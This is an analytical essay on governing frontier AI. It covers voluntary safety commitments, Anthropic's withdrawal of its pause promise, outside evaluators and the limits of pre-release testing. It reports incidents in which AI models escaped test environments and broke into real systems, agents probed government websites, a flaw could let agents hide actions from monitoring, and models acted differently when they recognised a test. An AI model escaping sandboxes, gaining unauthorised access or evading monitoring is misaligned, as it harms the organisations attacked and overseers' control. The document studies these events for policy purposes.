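At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025 and to say in them which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below an intolerable level. Keeping that promise could cost a company a great deal of money.

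METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories hadn't kept even the promise to publish. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and took until August to finish it. That month, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and publishing safety information about it only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

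Late in 2025, researchers at SaferAI, another nonprofit, graded the twelve frameworks against how older industries manage dangerous technology. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally hadn't put a number on the risk they would tolerate, or said what capability would make them pause development. Without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken its promise to stop there. A company could publish its framework on time, follow it fully and still release a model that most of the public would consider too dangerous.

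In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and American rules for medical devices, and rates the developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest design. He did the rating alone and warns that six cases can't establish causes. He counts an arrangement as accountable only if outsiders can see what a company does and some body can both compel an explanation and impose consequences. The Seoul frameworks let outsiders see a little of what companies do, but nobody can penalise a company for ignoring its own framework.

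### What happened in the chemical industry

To find out whether promises change behaviour, researchers need to compare companies that made them with similar companies that didn't. The American chemical industry offered that comparison. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the American industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of practice on pollution, safety and emergencies. At first it had no outside inspectors and no real penalty for members that ignored the codes.

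Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results in "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000). American plants must report their toxic emissions to a public federal register, whether or not their owners belong to any programme. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how toxic it was and estimated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit. They could then compare each plant's emissions with the expected level and track the plant for about ten years from 1987.

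Members tended to pollute more than comparable non-members. Emissions fell in both groups, but King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme made its members improve faster, and if anything they improved more slowly than non-members.

Looking only at the members of a voluntary programme can make it seem more effective than it was. For example, if members cut their emissions by 40% over a decade while similar plants outside the programme cut theirs by 45%, the members' figures alone would suggest that the programme had worked. Frontier AI developers can't be compared in this way because almost all of them have signed some set of AI commitments, leaving no comparable group that promised nothing.

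Later studies mostly agree with King and Lenox. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that joining Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it. In 2008, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled evaluations of several voluntary environmental programmes and found that participants did no better than non-participants overall, and did worst where companies checked their own performance. But Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in "Covenants with Weak Swords" (2005) that plants certified under ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard that requires outside audits, reduced their emissions more than they otherwise would have.

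The chemical industry is therefore a somewhat encouraging precedent, but only for promises that outsiders check. It is also an easier case than AI, because a plant can measure its emissions every year, while no register records the chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic. A developer could double or halve that chance, and the public record might not change.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

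Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training.

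Anthropic kept part of this promise when doing so took real work. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, which its evaluators thought might help a novice build a biological weapon, and applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. In a post about the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build these safeguards, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. It also describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, so the promise was moderately hard to keep.

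The same release exposed a promise that Anthropic had dropped. In 2023 it had committed to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic hadn't done so in the promised detail, since the warning signs that a model was approaching ASL-4 were missing. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website omitted the promise's removal, but a marked-up PDF linked from the same page showed it.

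Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. The policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, if a model could do the work of a top AI research team, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong case that even state-backed thieves couldn't steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. For itself, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, records of all its critical development work, and a published report with outside review. It says it can't commit unconditionally to following the stricter recommendations on its own.

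Much of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy now rests on two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments" and against which it will publicly grade itself. Risk Reports, published every three to six months, explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic also made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations too.

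Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while the others continued, the least careful would determine the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. It also thought a company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. In a statement that Firstpost quotes from Business Insider, it blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

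Anthropic is describing the assurance problem, which it has itself, and it draws much the same conclusion as supporters of compulsion. It writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely see the change as a broken promise, and that some now consider any developer's safety commitments worthless. Part of the dispute is about what Anthropic had promised. An online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, includes an admission that it was easy to think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. One commenter replies that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that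 the policy did exactly that, and that he should hold the company to it.

Anthropic can answer that it always meant to revise the policy, and that it changed the promise before any pause was due. It says that the situation it fears, in which one developer stops while careless ones carry on, hasn't arisen yet. If so, it hasn't failed to pause any model that it should have paused. But this does little to reassure a rival deciding whether to hold back its own model. A company's promise reassures rivals only if the company will keep it even when doing so hurts its business, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected that keeping it would. A company can't withdraw a law, although it can lobby to change one.

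### The pauses of 2026

Five months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic paused some of its training in response to hacking incidents that it and OpenAI disclosed in July. OpenAI also paused some of its training. This is some evidence for the cooperative view, since it suggests that a company that refuses to promise a pause may still choose one.

OpenAI paused training again in September, but reports conflict on whether it did so before or after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites during the summer. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the decision came hours after the disclosure, which makes the pause look like a response to bad publicity. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying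 that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start around 20 September, about five days before the disclosure.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI therefore seems to have stopped after something had gone wrong, but before the public knew about it.

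OpenAI used the time to have teams of its agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web relies on. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own systems and reported others to the software's maintainers.

However, OpenAI had said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and OpenAI itself decided when it was confident enough. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, published weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the patches.

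Eleven days is also a short delay for a company that releases models every few months. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more. The company had planned to release the model in October, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in late September that OpenAI had called off the release over safety concerns. It gave up the income from a new product before any customer had used it, which is what a pre-release control is supposed to achieve. But OpenAI decided this during a public scandal about its agents, when another accident would have been unusually damaging, so the decision is weaker evidence of what it would do in a quiet year.

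Most of the restraint in 2026 came after something had gone wrong, but Anthropic twice acted without waiting for harm. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 because of test results, and it gave defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview before releasing the model more widely.

Stopping after an accident works well if accidents start small, because the company can notice an escape, stop, repair the fault and continue with a safer next model. But if the first serious accident is an epidemic, the public needs the company to stop before it happens, based on a test result that may be wrong, while competitors with similar results carry on.

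Whether this record makes compulsion necessary depends partly on the standard of proof. The German judges who struck down the limit on new pharmacies required a high probability that milder rules would fail. Several good decisions under pressure, and a promise withdrawn before it came due, probably don't meet that standard. But the European Court of Justice let a state act on the fear that pharmacy owners would evade a milder rule. A legislator with a similar fear about AI developers could cite Anthropic's explanation of why it won't promise to stop alone.

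### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let in the outside evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September, but on rather different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the details. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR reports about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to them publicly. This is close to what Amodei promised, and it took about a month.

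The negotiations were harder than the announcement suggests. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing only one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, a consulting firm that will also evaluate Anthropic, already runs a joint business group with the company, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should evaluate it. Outside audits seem to have helped with ISO 14001, the environmental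 management standard, but an auditor that hopes to sell its client something else has a reason to be lenient.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and the systems that monitor models for bad behaviour.
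- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of whether finished models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation, so an employee who has noticed something alarming might well keep quiet.

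According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

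OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These are fair points about a pilot scheme, but Altman promised "employee-like access", and employees don't usually need permission to talk to their colleagues. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, until OpenAI fired him and two other people who worked on safety. He called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" and said the company was quietly retreating from it. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept the pledge, though he is glad that it admitted credible evaluators without being forced to.

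No law forced OpenAI to act, but it was under considerable legal pressure. California sued the company the week of the announcement, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Congress was considering several bills that would make outside evaluation compulsory. A developer in that position has an extra reason to keep its voluntary promises, since a visible failure would strengthen the case for a law.

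Developers have been keeping their voluntary promises in 2026 while legislators threatened them with stricter rules, so their good behaviour is hard to interpret. They might keep the promises less well if Congress withdrew the threat.

The evaluators also haven't yet faced the hardest case, which is finding a danger the developer can't patch. None of the reported terms lets them stop a release, so if METR found such a danger in an Anthropic model, it could publish a warning and Anthropic could still release the model the next day. Embarrassment might prevent that, but it would be a weaker deterrent if a rival had just released a similar model that no outsider had examined as closely.

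## Whether tests before release can carry the decision

Suppose METR found a danger that Anthropic couldn't patch, and an official had the legal power to block the release. That power would protect the public only if the tests behind it could distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. If they couldn't, the control would fail the suitability part of the proportionality test.

### A thousand models and one test

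Suppose developers submit 1,000 models for testing, 20 of them dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, the same rates as the official who decided alone in the earlier example. It stops 16 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, and lets 4 dangerous ones through.

Both sides could cite these results. Six of every seven blocked models are safe, so most of their developers have a fair complaint. But a model that passes has only about a 1 in 220 chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 in 50 before the test.

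Whether to follow the test depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to block a safe one:

| Policy | Dangerous models released (of 20) | Safe models blocked (of 980) | Best policy if a dangerous release is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 20 | 0 | Less than about 6 times as bad |
| Follow the test | 4 | 98 | About 6 to 220 times as bad |
| Block everything | 0 | 980 | More than about 220 times as bad |

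If blocking a safe model costs $500 million, following the test is the best policy when the expected damage from a dangerous release is between about $3 billion and $110 billion. Below that range the test blocks too many safe models, and above it the four dangerous models it misses do too much damage. If a wrongly flagged developer can clear its model in a further two-week review that costs $20 million, the lower limit falls to about $120 million, as long as the review doesn't also clear dangerous models.

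Relying on a less accurate test can still be the best policy, but in fewer cases. If the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, the range shrinks to between about 12 and 74 times as bad. If it catches only 10%, which is also the share of safe models it flags, the range disappears because the test is no better than drawing lots.

Nobody knows these error rates for frontier models. To measure how many dangerous models a test catches, researchers would need models they already knew to be dangerous, and no model has yet caused the sort of epidemic that the strictest controls are meant to prevent.

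### What drug approval takes for granted

Drug regulators have much better information about their tests. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether the conditions that make approval work for medicines also hold for frontier AI. (The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, is the US agency that approves medicines.)

Under approval regulation, companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they do, and it can demand good tests because it can refuse approval. A drug company also tends to earn more from its newest products than from its old ones, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next product, and frontier developers would have a similar reason.

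| What approval needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A molecule | A model that other people can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Companies that officials can find | A manageable number | Few at present, but cheaper training could add many |
| Measurable risks | Known harms and large trials | Harms without agreed probabilities, some of them unimagined |
| Visible testing | Companies register drugs before testing them on people | Developers disclose their tests unevenly |
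| An enforceable ban | Doctors and insurers help to keep unapproved drugs out | Large training runs are fairly visible, but foreign ones may escape the law |

Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of measurable risks may be the most important obstacle. Many medicines strain the liver, so drug regulators know to look for liver damage and have decades of statistics on it. Large trials also produce enough side effects for statisticians to estimate how common each one is. For AI, experts can list some possible disasters but can't assign reliable probabilities to them, and may not have thought of others. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teaming has the same weakness, because testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined.

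Changes after approval are a more practical problem. A pill stays the same when a patient takes it home, but a business can retrain a model or give it tools that its developer never tested. The regulator has to decide which changes need new approval and whether an incident with one version is evidence about another. The business making the change sometimes affects the risk more than the developer does, but it usually has less expertise and knows less about the model.

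A ban might be easier to enforce than it first appears, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice a developer that hadn't reported its work. Supervision on the scale of banking would be much harder. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while CAISI has a budget of $15 million for all its work. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to finish their tests. It approved a group of new drugs in 2008 on condition that their makers carry out 85 further studies, and five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments.

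### Learning from milder rules

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. They recommend policy experiments, partly because drug approval also began with weaker rules. In 1906 the US government got the power to inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but review before sale came only in the 1930s, and Congress didn't require proof that a drug worked until 1962. Pharmacology and statistics improved over the same period, which made the stricter rules more useful.

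Officials could learn from registration and reporting rules how to define a frontier model, which tests are informative and how developers try to avoid oversight. Different countries could try different rules and copy what works. This needn't lead them all to the weakest rules. European drug regulation, for example, was once laxer than American regulation but moved towards it. *Certified Safe* (2024) more openly favours considering approval for frontier AI, but it recommends steps for governments to take before they require it.

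Compulsory testing without a power to block release could be one of these experiments. Officials would record what each test predicted and compare it with what people did with the model after release. Within a few years they might have decent estimates of the tests' error rates for common harms, such as help with fraud. They would learn much less about the error rates for epidemics, because a model that wrongly passed might do no harm for years.

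The history of medicines also shows that people can die while regulators learn this way. American officials gained the power to review drugs before sale after a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that society might struggle to recover from the most severe AI risks, which may call for stricter rules from the start. Regulators can usefully experiment to find out which rule reduces fraud, but experimenting is a poor way to learn how to prevent an epidemic.

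### How good the tests are now

Tests can make frontier models look more or less dangerous than they are. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in use. Many tests use multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer through shortcuts without the skill the test is supposed to measure. A regulator who relied on such a test could block a model that wasn't capable of much harm.

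Other tests miss real problems. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on standard tests as the more reliable versions. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a dangerous ability may go undetected.

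Even a good test can become too easy. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert takes. In January 2026 it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). On 8 May, a little over three months later, it added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the enlarged collection.

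METR would have trouble adding longer tasks because it usually measures a task's length by paying skilled people to attempt it. A 200-hour task would occupy one expert for about five working weeks. The lengths of some existing tasks are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this could lower the strongest models' time horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% one.

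How much the 16-hour limit matters depends on what a law uses the test for. If a law required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 8 hours, METR's tasks could still identify the models it covered, because 8 hours is within the range they can measure. But if developers could avoid the safeguards by showing that a model's time horizon was below 40 hours, the tasks couldn't establish whether a model above the 16-hour limit qualified.

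In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted attempts that broke a task's rules as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

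That conclusion may well be right, but a regulator who adopted it would be relying partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had a legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A law could fix these problems by guaranteeing evaluators access and the right to publish, which would be easier than fixing the tests.

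### Evidence that arrives after the decision

The best evidence about a danger can take much longer to collect than a developer takes to release its next model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills involved in making viruses. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions.

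Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is evidence against assuming that a model that does well on biology questions will also be a great help in a laboratory. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial is weaker evidence that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to 2.6 times.

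The trial included models from the Claude Opus 4 series, which Anthropic had launched in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026. A regulator who had waited for them would have held Claude Opus 4 back for nine months and still not had a clear answer. The trial was also out of date by the time it was published. Two days later, METR added a measurement of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to its website. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate of the risk from frontier models, since both the models and people's skill at using them are improving.

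Decisions before release will therefore have to rely mostly on faster and weaker tests. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so that measurement would fit into a short review. Slow trials can still help by showing which fast tests predict what people can do in a real laboratory. Regulators could then give those tests more weight when judging later models.

### Harm before any release

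A control at release can't prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they broke into parts of the company's own research systems and Hugging Face's. A regulator with complete power over releases would have had nothing to block, because OpenAI hadn't asked to release the internal research model that was mainly responsible.

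OpenAI might have prevented the Hugging Face breach by acting sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. If OpenAI had been required to report such escapes promptly, officials could have learned of them before the models reached another company.

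After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets, but someone had set up the test environment incorrectly. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and that the incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype.

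At a rate of three incidents in 141,006 runs, an evaluator who ran 1,000 tests would have about a 2% chance of seeing at least one. The real chance depends on the test setup as well as the model, but a short review will tend to miss rare behaviour. A developer who runs the model hundreds of thousands of times is much more likely to see it.

OpenAI's models had reduced safeguards during the tests, like the models that developers may give to CAISI. Reducing safeguards helps a test catch dangerous models, but it also makes the test more dangerous to run. A law that required more testing without requiring secure test environments could cause more incidents like those in July.

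Controls could begin earlier. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, some later changes to a model, or operating the data centres where developers train and store frontier models. A good reason to start before release is that, as Bengio and colleagues note, leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also cover internal use, but they require an imminent catastrophic risk, which people may not recognise until after a model has escaped.

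Approval before internal use can't depend on tests of the finished model, because running those tests is a kind of internal use. Officials would have to base their decision on the developer's security and what earlier models had done. Drug companies face a similar problem and solve it in stages. They test a drug on animals before seeking permission to test it on people, and later need separate approval to sell it. A developer could likewise need permission to run a powerful model in a secure environment, then to give it to staff, and finally to release it. Each stage would provide evidence for the next, but each approval could also cause delay. Officials can also observe internal use much less easily than a release.

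### Who has to prove what

When tests are inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence shows that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous and 30 are safe, and leaves the other 60 in doubt. Developers may release 90 of them if a regulator has to prove danger before blocking a model, but only 30 if developers have to prove safety before releasing one.

Supporters of strict controls would put the burden of proof on the developer, because it chose to create the risk, expects to profit from the release and has the best access to the model. If the regulator had to prove danger, a developer could benefit from skipping a test that might give an alarming result, whereas a missing test counts against a developer that has to prove safety.

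A developer could try to meet this burden with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case starts with a specific claim, for example that releasing a model won't give a beginner much help with a biological weapon. It then divides the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see where the argument is weak.

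Joshua Clymer and his co-authors applied the method to AI in "Safety Cases" (2024). A developer can argue that its model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, or that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could. The paper also considers relying on the advice of trustworthy AI systems once models become much more powerful. Capability tests mainly support the first argument. As models exceed the limits of those tests, developers will have to rely more on their safeguards, and evaluators will have to spend more time trying to break them.

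A safety case can be worthless if the people who write it already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe. They presumably wanted it to be safe, but that did not help them find the fault. An AI developer that sincerely cares about safety could make the same mistake, so someone outside the company should be responsible for challenging its safety case.

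Opponents can object that if nobody can prove a model safe, making developers prove it amounts to a ban. Bengio and colleagues support the premise, reporting that computer scientists can't yet provide "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Other safety-critical industries, by contrast, often have to meet numerical reliability standards. A rule that demanded such assurances today would block even the safest frontier model. Such a rule would also seem to call for the strict standard the German court applied to the limit on new pharmacies.

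The objection is much weaker if a developer that can't prove its model safe has options other than withholding it. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help beginners develop biological weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards. A law could make release with additional safeguards the normal result of an inconclusive test. It could also allow a limited release to trusted customers while evaluators collected more evidence.

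Regulators could instead ask whether a model adds much risk beyond what existing models pose. Developers could meet this standard more easily, but small increases add up. If each of ten successive models is 10% more dangerous than the one before, the last is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model that preceded all ten. Regulators would therefore need a fixed limit as well.

For the largest possible harms, a temporary ban might be right. In the example with 1,000 models, if blocking a safe model costs $500 million, blocking every model is best once the expected harm from releasing a dangerous one exceeds about $110 billion. A 1 in 1,000 chance of the $100 trillion epidemic considered earlier is an expected harm of $100 billion, just below that limit, while a 1 in 500 chance is well above it. But blocking every new model would probably cost more per model than a single mistaken block, because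 customers couldn't switch to a rival's new model. At $5 billion per safe model, a ban is best only if a dangerous model has more than about a 1 in 90 chance of causing the epidemic. Current tests can't reliably distinguish a 1 in 90 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance.

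## Whether voluntary and compulsory rules can be told apart

A developer might run the same safety test because it promised to, because a large customer insisted, or because a law required it. The reason matters to the argument about compulsion, since a compulsory rule is unnecessary if a voluntary one would work as well. This comparison assumes that people can tell which rules are voluntary, but in June 2026 they couldn't agree whether a new federal programme for testing models was. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who complained that the programme was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who saw in it a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'".

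### Threats, offers and baselines

Philosophers usually approach this problem by asking what makes something a threat. Robert Nozick began the modern discussion in an essay called "Coercion" (1969). Suppose an official wants to stop a developer from releasing a model. On Nozick's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets it out, the official coerces the developer only if all of these are true:

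1. The official aims to keep the developer from releasing the model.
2. The official communicates a claim to the developer.
3. According to the claim, the official will respond to a release with something that makes releasing worse for the developer than holding back.
4. The developer finds the claim credible.
5. The developer doesn't release the model.
6. Part of its reason is to make that response less likely.

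So a law can be compulsory without coercing everyone who has to obey it. A developer that would have held its model back anyway, purely out of concern for safety, doesn't meet the sixth condition. If its rival holds back to avoid a fine, the same law coerces the rival. The shared aim may therefore reduce the amount of coercion a law involves, but it doesn't make the law any less compulsory. (Some philosophers look at what the official does and not at how the developer responds. They could call the law coercive in both cases.)

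These conditions don't yet separate threats from offers. A robber will hurt you unless you hand over your money, and a travel agent will withhold a holiday unless you pay. The difference is that if you refuse, the robber leaves you worse off than you would normally be, while the travel agent leaves you where you were. Philosophers call your normal situation the baseline.

Nozick saw that "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer by the first meaning but a threat by the second, because nobody should be beating the slave. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick uses the one that the person receiving the proposal would prefer. But preferences can't settle every case, since most people would prefer free electricity, and a power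 company doesn't coerce its customers by cutting off those who refuse to pay.

Alan Wertheimer, in *Coercion* (1987), relies on the moral baseline. On his account, a proposal coerces a person only if refusing would leave her worse off than she ought to be, usually because someone would violate her rights, and she has no reasonable choice except to give in.

Wertheimer's account fits the case of the slave, but we can't use it to tell whether a pre-release control is coercive until we decide what developers have a right to do. A law against releasing a dangerous model coerces a developer that has a right to release it. Without that right, the developer is left no worse off than it ought to be, so the law doesn't coerce it. Anyone who opposes licensing as coercive in this sense, or defends it by denying that it is, has therefore already assumed an answer to the main dispute.

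### Losing a government contract

Many cases in which no law applies also depend on the choice of baseline. If the army will buy a model only after testing it, a developer that refuses the test loses a sale it had no claim to, so the army has made an offer.

Suppose a developer has supplied the army with translation software for five years. Officials say they will cancel the contract unless the developer also submits its new chatbot for testing. The developer expected the contract to continue, so the proposal is a threat when judged against what usually happens. Simons, in the *San Diego Law Review*, similarly defines a government threat as a proposal to make a citizen who refuses a condition worse off than she would otherwise be.

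The answer is less certain under the moral baseline, and people who agree on every fact could still disagree about it. If officials may choose suppliers however they like, cancelling the contract takes away nothing the developer had a right to. If they have to judge each product on its merits, cancelling one contract over a different product wrongs the developer, and the proposal is a threat.

Even if an official's letter is a threat, it may coerce some developers and not others, depending on how much they rely on the government for revenue. A developer that earns 2% of its revenue from the government can reasonably refuse, but one that earns 60% probably can't.

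David Zimmerman argued that some offers are coercive too. In one version of his example, an employer prevents a destitute woman from leaving an island, then offers her a job at a wage that barely keeps her alive. The job is better than destitution, but worse than what she could have found if the employer had let her leave. Similarly, officials might block a model's release, then offer to unblock it if the developer accepts new tests. The offer leaves the developer better off only compared with being blocked. Whether it is coercive depends on whether the block was justified, which is again the disputed question.

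### Four questions about a rule

It is easier to classify a rule by facts that both sides can check:

1. Who wrote it?
2. Who may decline it?
3. Who checks whether developers follow it?
4. What happens after a breach?

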